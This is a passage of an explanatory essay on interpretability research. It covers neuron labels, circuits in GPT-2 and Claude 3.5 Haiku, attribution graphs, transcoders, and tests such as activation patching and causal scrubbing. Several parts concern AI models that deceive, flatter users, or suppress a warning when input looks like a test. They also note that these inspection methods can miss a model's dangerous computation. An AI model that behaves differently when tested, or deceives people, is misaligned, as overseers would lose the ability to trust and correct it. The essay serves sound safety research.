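A label that misses part of what a neuron contributes is a bigger problem. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write the labels. Using only a label, a judge model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text contains few near misses, a weakness Huang and colleagues also found in earlier scoring methods. A harder test was to use the label to write new text that activated the neuron. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the label were wrong about what the neuron responds to.

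The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activations with ones that a model had simulated from the label. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. So good labels capture most of what these neurons do when they are strongly active, but they miss a sizeable part, and the predictions are less precise for weaker activations.

Weak activations may matter little to a model's average performance on ordinary text. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's expert blocks to zero, its loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, this would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%. But a rare behaviour could depend on weak activations without affecting the average much, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour rather than describe the usual ones.

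A label can also describe what activates a neuron but miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to write "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic label based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. Because password cracking and the Gospels look unrelated, a reader of those texts might well call the neuron polysemantic, even though its effect on the output is simple. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons are readable, but only if their labels describe what they do as well as what activates them.

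Nanda accepts that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but he thinks it will be hard to guarantee that their account is complete. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of aligning AI, is much more pessimistic. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

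Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% describe different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose main job he can recognise. Hilton seems to mean how much of the computation researchers can account for, which is far more demanding. A visitor to a factory might recognise 90% of the machines and still be unable to explain how the factory makes anything. Hilton's figure is better read as a judgement than as a measurement, since there is no agreed way to count a model's inner workings. But even someone who thinks the figure is far too low can accept that recognising a neuron is only a small part of explaining it.

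### How the jobs combine

Nanda's other objection, made with a deliberately silly example, is that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Both labels could be correct without giving any hint of the plan. The same problem arises in Networks P and Q, where everything depends on what the next step does with a and b. Nanda therefore thinks researchers have to explain how neurons connect into circuits.

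Cammarata acknowledges that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He replies that deception is "a useful initial frame", but he expects a model's deceptive behaviour to come from many smaller building blocks, which researchers will have to look inside the model to identify. If he is right, no neuron will have the label "deception", and someone will have to work out which harmless-looking neurons produce it together.

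There is some evidence that combinations can be readable. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable. It's much less clear whether this holds for plans or for the choice between honesty and deception, where nobody has a list of related concepts to compare the neurons with.

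According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. The first criticism was fair enough in October but seems harsh now that the companion paper is out. The second is harder to answer, because the companion paper mostly tests single neurons. It does trace each neuron's neighbours, but it does so to describe that neuron.

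A deeper problem is that some behaviour may not correspond to any unit. That would contradict the strong feature hypothesis, that every mechanism breaks down into directions that each have their own function. A weaker version, that many directions have their own function, is well supported, and nearly all work on latents depends on it. But only the strong version would justify hoping that a complete catalogue of units has an entry for everything the model does.

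Chess programs show how the strong version could fail. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful, but no part of the program represented any such rule. A program might, for example, score positions higher when its pieces can reach more squares. A queen in the middle of an empty board can reach 27 squares and a knight only 8, so the program would often bring its queen out early. Someone could correctly label every line of the code, including "count the squares each piece can reach", and still not expect the early queen moves.

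*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises this kind of doubt about language models. If a model tends to flatter its users, the tendency might be a direction that researchers can find and switch off, or it might come from the way hundreds of correctly labelled units work together, as the chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early comes from its parts working together. None of those parts is labelled "queen out early". A defender of the strong hypothesis can reply that the behaviour still follows from the labelled parts, but deriving it also requires knowing how the parts interact and working through the consequences.

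### Checking the combinations

Even if the combinations are readable, reading them takes more work when they involve more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. The test kept the strongest activations, set the rest to zero, and allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss as the Goodfire study. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

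This complicates Cammarata's claim that larger models are easier to read. Their neurons may well be narrower and easier to recognise one at a time, but more of them are involved at once. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, 14,000 neurons form about 100 million pairs, while in the largest, 286,000 form about 41 billion, roughly 400 times as many. The Qwen model that Goodfire tested is sparser than Gemma, but less so than the headline figure of 7.8% suggests. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and left one always-on expert untouched. With that expert included and all the neurons ranked together, the model needs 12%.

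These counts cover everything a model uses to predict a token, including grammar and spelling. A question about one behaviour will usually involve far fewer neurons, and methods for tracing connections are supposed to find them. The counts are therefore most worrying for someone who wants to rule out a dangerous combination anywhere in the model.

Cammarata's crossword would help with this if it works, because each correct description would leave fewer possibilities to check. But errors can also compound. If an agent uses one neuron's label to describe the next, a mistake in the first label will make a wrong description of the second look better. In a crossword, you usually discover a wrong letter because it eventually makes a crossing answer impossible. Plain-language labels are much more flexible, so a wrong one can still fit its neighbours. In Network Q, the output label "medical question"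 would fit well enough that nobody would notice the mistake until they tried a medical question that looked like a test.

### Whether a unit has a meaning of its own

The thought experiment has assumed so far that a unit can have a correct label on its own. Holists about meaning deny this. They think that a word has meaning only through its connections with other words in a whole system. Applied to networks, holism implies that b means different things in P and Q, because it helps to trigger a warning in P and prevents one in Q, even though it responds to the same inputs in both. A holist would say that the catalogue is wrong before anyone combines its labels, because it gives the same label to units with different meanings.

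Taken to the extreme, this view makes labelling pointless. If a unit's meaning depended on every connection in the network, changing any weight would change the meaning of every unit, and no two models could share a feature. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore similarly argued that holism in general would leave no two people with the same belief. Evidence from language models also counts against the extreme version. Bricken and colleagues found nearly the same Arabic latent in two separately trained models. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, which would be surprising if a neuron's meaning depended on its exact place in the network.

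A moderate holism is much more plausible, and researchers on both sides of the argument about neurons seem to accept something like it. Cammarata uses a neuron's neighbours to work out what it means, and Tigges and colleagues define its modes partly by what later neurons do with its output. On this view, "looks like a test" correctly describes what activates b, but a full account of b would also have to include the weight that determines whether it triggers the warning, as in one network, or prevents it, as in the other. Researchers then can't finish the labels before studying the connections, because the labels are supposed to describe the connections too.

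## From separate features to circuits

To tell Networks P and Q apart, we had to read the weight between two correctly labelled units. A circuit is a set of units and the connections through which they carry out a particular computation, so a description of a circuit should include information about those connections. Researchers looked for circuits in language models before they had large catalogues of latents, and they first described circuits in terms of parts much larger than latents.

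### A circuit for filling in a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small does indirect object identification, the task on which Makelov and colleagues later tested SAEs. In a typical example, the model should complete "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name is typically about 35 times as likely.

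The circuit consists of attention heads. GPT-2 Small has 144 of them, with 12 working in parallel in each attention block. At each token, a head gives every position up to that point a weight, called its attention, and copies information mainly from the positions with the most weight. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that are mainly responsible for the model's performance on this task, and sorted them into seven classes.

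| Class of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that copy to locate the first one |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the sentence, pass on which name is the repeated one |
| Name mover heads | At the end, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
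| Negative name mover heads | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are switched off |

Together, the heads find the names, rule out the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues discovered this by working backwards from the model's output. They ran the model on one sentence but, along chosen routes to later parts of the model, replaced a head's contribution with its contribution on a similar sentence about three other people. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, the head mattered along that route. They first found the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on.

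Tracing the circuit revealed a role for the induction heads that their label alone would not have suggested. Earlier work had described such heads as completing repeated patterns, so that after "A B" and another "A" they help to predict "B". In this circuit, they mainly signal the position of the first "John", and later heads use that signal to keep attention away from it.

The circuit also led to a correct prediction. If the model depends on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When the researchers inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as one saying she had a good day, GPT-2 Small rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

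When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the model about as well, so a high score on this test does not show that a circuit is complete. The researchers found the backup heads only when they switched off all the name movers and the preference fell by just 5%. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst cases, the gap was almost as large as the model's whole preference for the right name, and most of these sets had no obvious interpretation.

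Wang and colleagues also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and they left the MLP blocks running without studying them closely. When all the MLP blocks after the first were switched off, the model couldn't do the task at all. So even for sentences built from 15 templates, the explanation depended on parts of the model that nobody had explained. GPT-2 Small's circuit is much bigger than the task requires. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) reports that a one-layer model with two heads and no MLP, trained only on this task, solves it perfectly.

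### Building a readable stand-in

Whole heads are rather coarse units, because one head can do unrelated things in different texts. Barez and colleagues point out that the parts of such circuits are mostly hard to understand directly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes Anthropic's method for building circuits from latents instead, which also covers the MLP blocks.

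An SAE isn't ideal for tracing circuits because it reconstructs the activations at one point in the model without approximating the computation that leads to the next point. A transcoder approximates that computation for an MLP block by learning to predict the block's output from its input. It uses only a few active latents at a time, and these latents can stand in for the block's neurons.

Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. The predicted output of the third block, for example, is

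y′₃ = D₁₃f₁ + D₂₃f₂ + D₃₃f₃

where f₁ lists the activations of the first layer's latents and D₁₃ contains the directions in which they write to the third block. As with an SAE, training reduces the error while penalising the activity of the latents. The largest transcoders had 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

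Swapping the transcoder in for the MLP blocks produces a replacement model. It is a fairly poor copy, since the errors of early layers feed into later ones. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.)

For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a corrected version. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP block's output and the transcoder's, and add these differences back in as error nodes. They also fix each head's attention, and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors, at their values from the original run. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original. It would do so even if the transcoder were bad, so the match is not evidence that the two models work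 in the same way.

Fixing these values makes a latent's direct contribution to another latent's input equal to its own activation times a weight. Suppose a latent for saying "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" latent (activation 2, weight 1.5), a "say a capital" latent (activation 1, weight 2) and an error node that contributes −0.5. Its total input is 3 + 2 − 0.5 = 4.5. Without the "Texas" latent it would be 1.5, a prediction we couldn't make from the labels alone. An attribution graph shows all such contributions on one prompt, from the tokens through the active latents and error nodes to the output.

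The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it, keeping only the nodes and connections that most influence the output. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

The last step is to group similar latents by hand. In a prompt about the made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents responded to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three latents as one unit. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) is a later attempt to reduce the manual work.

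Grouping latents makes the graphs readable but leaves room for judgement. Twelve prompts led Claude 3.5 Haiku to write "during", yet no latent was active on all twelve, so a box labelled "say during" would contain different latents on different prompts. The simplified diagrams also leave out latents that the model needs but the researchers consider boring, such as those indicating that a prompt is about maths.

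### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its first example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

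A list of the active latents can't settle this, because the "Texas" latents might be active without affecting the answer. But in the attribution graph, the "Dallas" group contributes to the "Texas" group, and the "capital" group to a "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" then both contribute to "say Austin", which raises the score for "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside these two steps, a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

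The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They chose the labels and groups first, then suppressed each group by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to give answers that weren't capitals.

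For a more specific test, they traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph that ran through "California" to "Sacramento". When they then suppressed the "Texas" latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

If Claude had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this swap shouldn't have produced the capital of California. The result is good evidence that the model can use the state as an intermediate step, but it doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes through that step and how much through the shortcut, since the researchers chose how strongly to push the latents. Swapping in places that weren't US states sometimes took a stronger push. The researchers put most weight on the effects on the model's output, because the way they applied the changes guaranteed some of the measured effects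 on other latents.

### How much the graphs miss

The Dallas prompt was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the successful cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They warn that anyone using the method to check a model's safety would be quite likely to miss the computation that mattered.

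One reason is the size of the errors. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues measure the effect on a graph with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that don't come from error nodes, weighted by each node's importance. The replacement score is the share of the influence from the prompt to the output that passes through no error nodes. A representative graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because errors add up along a path. If 80% of the input at each step is error-free, only 64% of the influence avoids error nodes over two steps, and 41% over four.

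An average can also hide complete failures on individual prompts. When a request to write malware used garbled spelling, Claude refused it, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. We should expect many attempts to misuse a model to be unlike ordinary text, as this request was.

Newer transcoders have brought modest gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a design that beat a per-layer TopK transcoder, in which each latent writes only to its own layer, by 0.04 on replacement and 0.008 on completeness. Transcoders may not always be better than neurons, however. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder latents are effectively individual neurons. With 10 to 100 active units, graphs built from the strongest neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs from one family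 of transcoders, but scored at least as high as graphs from TopK transcoders.

The graphs also leave out inactive latents. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, but a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. To explain why the model answers a question about Jordan, we need to know why these latents are inactive, but the graph doesn't show them. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". The same problem arises with network Q. Its output is zero on a medical question that looks like a test, so a graph of active units wouldn't show what had prevented the warning.

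### Why the model looks where it looks

The graphs also held each head's attention fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph for this prompt showed only that the second "Sally" came from the first. It didn't explain why the model attended to that word rather than another.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled part of this gap four months later. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions by multiplying a vector from one with a vector from the other, and these scores determine its attention. If researchers write both vectors as sums of latents, they can expand the product and see how much each pair of latents contributes to the score. With 100 active latents at each position there are 10,000 pairs, so they look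 at the largest contributions.

On the "Sally" prompt, the important heads respond to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle latents within these heads' attention calculation, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They also explained part of how the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Certain heads attend to answers on which "correct answer" latents are active, and moving this activity to another option changed the model's choice. But the researchers couldn't fully explain how the model identified the correct answer, because error nodes hid the earlier steps.

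Their most surprising example was the question "Is a banana yellow?" They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some attention heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others do so when it doesn't. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the input to these heads' attention flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check whether a sum is right.

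Kamath and colleagues used SAEs rather than transcoders to separate the heads' contributions, but this means the connections through the MLP blocks are no longer simple multiplications and may hold only for inputs very close to the one studied. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head did not attend to the other positions. Attention is easier to explain in models trained to use less of it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that after such training, explaining a connection in a GPT-2 graph took about a sixteenth as many pairs of positions.

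### Transcoders that take shortcuts

All these graphs depend on the replacement model reaching its answers in roughly the same way as the original. In Anthropic's tests, one latent's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first latent in the original model. A change had reasonably similar effects in the two models one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

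In February 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gave a reason to expect a particular kind of mismatch. The researchers built a tiny network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It takes four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

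If a differs from b, either e or f is 1, and if c differs from d, either g or h is 1. The network needs a second step to combine these results, so its second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents acted as a lookup table, with one latent for each of the four inputs in which the two values in each pair differ, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer. Its circuit therefore represents the computation as a single step, but switching off the second-layer neuron in the real network removes the answer. A transcoder whose latents could write only to their own layer found both steps.

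The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it is smaller when one latent writes to several layers than when a separate latent writes to each. The penalty on an active latent depends on the length of all its output directions joined into one long vector. A latent that writes with equal strength to four layers therefore incurs roughly √4 = 2 times the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, while four separate latents would incur 4 times the penalty.

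Anthropic's researchers had already noticed a version of this. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer transcoder showed a seven-step chain consisting only of "Copenhagen" latents, which the cross-layer version merged into the first layer. Merging them is convenient if the later steps only repeat the first. But the per-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph left this out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that if the original model also uses this reinforcement, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to it.

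The 2026 researchers also found two very different explanations for how Google's Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after a list of other verbs in a common software licence. The per-layer graph combined latents for forms of "sell" with general latents for present-tense verbs. The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. Suppressing the verb latents made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. This suggests that the cross-layer graph missed something the model uses. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept that the per-layer transcoder could be wrong instead.

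One critic replied that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the tiny network on values other than 1 and −1. The researchers liked the test but pointed out that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still work differently. That difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a model reasoned or memorised, but not to someone who only wants to predict its outputs. The researchers also suggested penalising latents separately for each layer they write to, but a reader who tried this on a Qwen model saw little change in how activity was spread across the layers.

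This criticism casts little doubt on the intermediate step in the Dallas graph, because the bias is towards graphs with too few steps. The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful, because it's the kind of shortcut that a cross-layer transcoder could itself have introduced.

### From one prompt to the whole network

An attribution graph describes one prompt. To know what a model does in general, we would want to know which connections between latents hold on every prompt. Researchers have found such connections in narrow areas. Ameisen and colleagues examined latents that were active when Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers below 100, and could interpret most of the connections between them. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the rough size of the sum along one path and works out its last digit along another. Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can check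 a latent on every possible problem. When they had relied on ordinary text, they mislabelled some latents. For example, they thought a latent responded to any sum ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

Across a whole model, the main obstacle is interference between weights. Suppose a network only needs to copy A, B and C, the three features that shared two neurons, to the next layer. A should then connect only to A, with a weight of 1. But the weight between two features is the dot product of the direction that one writes and the direction that the other reads, and for A and B this is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. Someone reading the weights would conclude that A inhibits B, although this connection has no purpose. It does little harm, because A and B are rarely present together and the ReLU removes the negative reading when A appears alone.

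Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying single prompts. They think it may be the fundamental obstacle to analysing whole networks. The unwanted weights can be as large as the useful ones, so ignoring small weights doesn't help. With 30 million latents, there are also about 450 trillion pairs.

Researchers can discard connections between latents that are never active together. But this also discards any connection through which one latent always prevents another from activating. In Network Q, "looks like a test" and the warning are never active together, so this filter would remove the one connection that explains why the warning is missing.

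In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured the problem in a one-layer model. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection could only make the predictions worse. Writing out all the connections between the model's tokens, positions, latents and outputs turned its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Removing the 70% of these weights that least affected the predictions raised the loss by only 0.01.

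That still left about 100 million weights. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped the model at least slightly on average. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking the weights would help much. They think researchers need different units, chosen so that most connections between them don't matter.

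## How an explanation is tested, and whether only one can pass

A circuit is a hypothesis about which parts of a model produce a behaviour, and researchers test it mainly by changing those parts. A circuit is necessary if the model loses the behaviour without it. It is sufficient if it produces the behaviour while the rest of the model is switched off or held at uninformative values. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour, including backups and parts that work against it. A circuit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Wang and colleagues' simplified circuit for filling in a name was about as sufficient as their full circuit but less complete, because it left out two classes of heads.

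### A network small enough to check by hand

This network takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. It computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1:

u = ReLU(x + y), v = ReLU(x + y − 1), output = u − 2v

We read an output above 0.5 as the answer 1 and anything else as 0.

| Inputs | u | v | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
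| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The basic method is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs: a clean run on the original input, a corrupt run on an input that lacks the relevant information, and a run with one activation swapped. Putting a corrupt value into the clean run tests whether a part of the network is necessary for the behaviour, while putting a clean value into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient.

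Suppose (1, 1) is the clean input and (1, 0) the corrupt one. Copying v from the corrupt run into the clean run gives 2 − 0 = 2, which changes the answer from 0 to 1. Copying v from the clean run into the corrupt run gives 1 − 2 = −1, which restores the clean answer. So v is necessary and sufficient for the difference between these two inputs, while the same swaps with u change neither answer. But the network needs u, since it could never answer 1 without it. Patching doesn't reveal this because it only tests for information that differs between the two inputs, and both contain a 1.

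A sufficiency score also depends on the choice of inputs. With v fixed at zero, u alone gives the right answer on three of the four inputs but fails on (1, 1). On a dataset where (1, 1) was rare, u would look like a nearly perfect circuit.

### What to put in place of a part

To ablate an activation, researchers can replace it with zero, its average, or its value from another input (resampling). The result can reverse depending on which replacement they use.

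Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small Qwen model questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also carried over to new questions. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, however, hardly changed the lead. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model needed these neurons to be near their usual level, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular question. Most researchers would take the zeroing results alone as good evidence that the neurons help the model to pick the right capital.

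### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by swapping values that, if the hypothesis is right, shouldn't change the answer. If u carries only whether at least one input is 1, we can replace its value on (1, 0) with its value on (1, 1). The output rises from 1 to 2, but the answer is still 1. If the claim were instead that u carries only whether both inputs are 1, we could use its value from (0, 0), since neither (0, 0) nor (1, 0) has both inputs equal to 1. The answer would change to 0, so that claim is wrong.

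On a full-size model, the tester makes many random swaps at once from those that the hypothesis permits, then measures how much of the model's performance remains. A vague hypothesis can't easily pass, because it has to specify which inputs are interchangeable for each part. But a hypothesis that overstates how much information a part carries permits fewer swaps, so it is easier to pass. At the extreme, a hypothesis that every detail matters permits no swaps and passes automatically.

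Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. It requires a mapping from the network's states to the values of the algorithm's variables. The mapping must commute with interventions, meaning that changing the network's state and then applying the mapping must give the same result as applying the mapping first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

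One algorithm for XOR computes p, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and q, which is 1 if both are. It answers 1 if p is 1 and q is 0. To map the network to this algorithm, we translate u = 0 as p = 0, u = 1 or 2 as p = 1, and v directly as q. If we run the network on (1, 0) but swap in the value of v from (1, 1), the output is −1 and the answer is 0. Setting q to 1 in the algorithm also gives 0. The network and the algorithm agree on every possible swap of values for u and v, so the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which they agree, is 100%.

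A different algorithm counts the ones and answers 1 if the count is one. The neuron u always equals this count, but mapping the count to u alone fails the test. If we give u its value from (1, 1) on the input (1, 0), the network answers 1, while the algorithm with a count of two answers 0. If we map the count to u and v together, and always swap both, the accuracy is 100% again. So two algorithms with different intermediate steps pass the same kind of test on a network with two neurons. We might prefer the first because it also predicts what happens when we swap u and v separately.

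### When later parts compensate

When researchers ablate one part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss. This is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported it for whole attention layers, and the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found are another example.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, with how far that score falls when they ablate the head by resampling its output. In their illustration, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2 because later parts of the model make up the other 0.3. Anyone who looked only at the ablation would greatly underestimate the head's contribution.

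Self-repair has been found in many heads in the later layers of several model families. For example, when a late head in Llama 7B was ablated on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, a single neuron in the final layer made up for 10% of that effect in over 40% of cases.

Some of this self-repair happens because later neurons normally cancel part of what a head contributes. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the score falls by only 0.3. The rescaling that a model applies before its output is another cause. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, and the model divides by a number proportional to the vector's length, so everything that remains is amplified. This happened on 91% of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined for one head in a small Pythia model. By their rough estimate, rescaling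 makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This kind of self-repair doesn't require the model to have learned a backup.

Self-repair is usually partial, but it varies widely from token to token and sometimes overcorrects. Rushing and Nanda think that circuit searches will usually still find the most important heads, because a few heads matter far more than the rest, but could give the wrong result for borderline ones.

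Ablating one part at a time can also miss important parts. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, cut three connections in GPT-2, singly and in pairs, and tested how accurately the model filled in names. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or more when they cut any one connection, but fell to about 31% when they cut any two. The three connections form a single chain that one cut already breaks, so the second cut must do its damage through other routes. Testing the connections separately would not have revealed this.

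### How many explanations pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation can meet the field's criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network is small enough to enumerate its possible circuits.

The researchers first looked for circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data when the rest of the network was removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value had to be consistent with the neuron's activation and with the gates feeding into it. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000.

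They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms and searching for neurons that could implement them. One algorithm checks for "A or B" and "not both", while the other checks for "A but not B" and "B but not A". Both algorithms fitted the network with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 different ways.

These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, since a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a different circuit. But the two algorithms have different intermediate steps, and the test couldn't distinguish between them. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks,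 so their explanations may be more constrained than those of toy networks, but this hasn't been shown.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for circuits that still fill in the right name when every other connection is set to zero, and penalised the search for reusing connections from earlier circuits. Two of the circuits they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Both also passed the researchers' test of completeness, because the rest of the model did no better than guessing when either circuit was removed.

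This result is strange because removing the first circuit leaves all but 96 of the second circuit's connections in place, and the second circuit solves the task perfectly by itself. Either the 96 shared connections are vital, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. Some evidence suggests that a core of connections is vital. Across 20 circuits, the 11 connections they all shared scored over 90% on their own. When the researchers banned three core connections, the search found no circuit that scored above 80%, unless they split the task by the order of the names.

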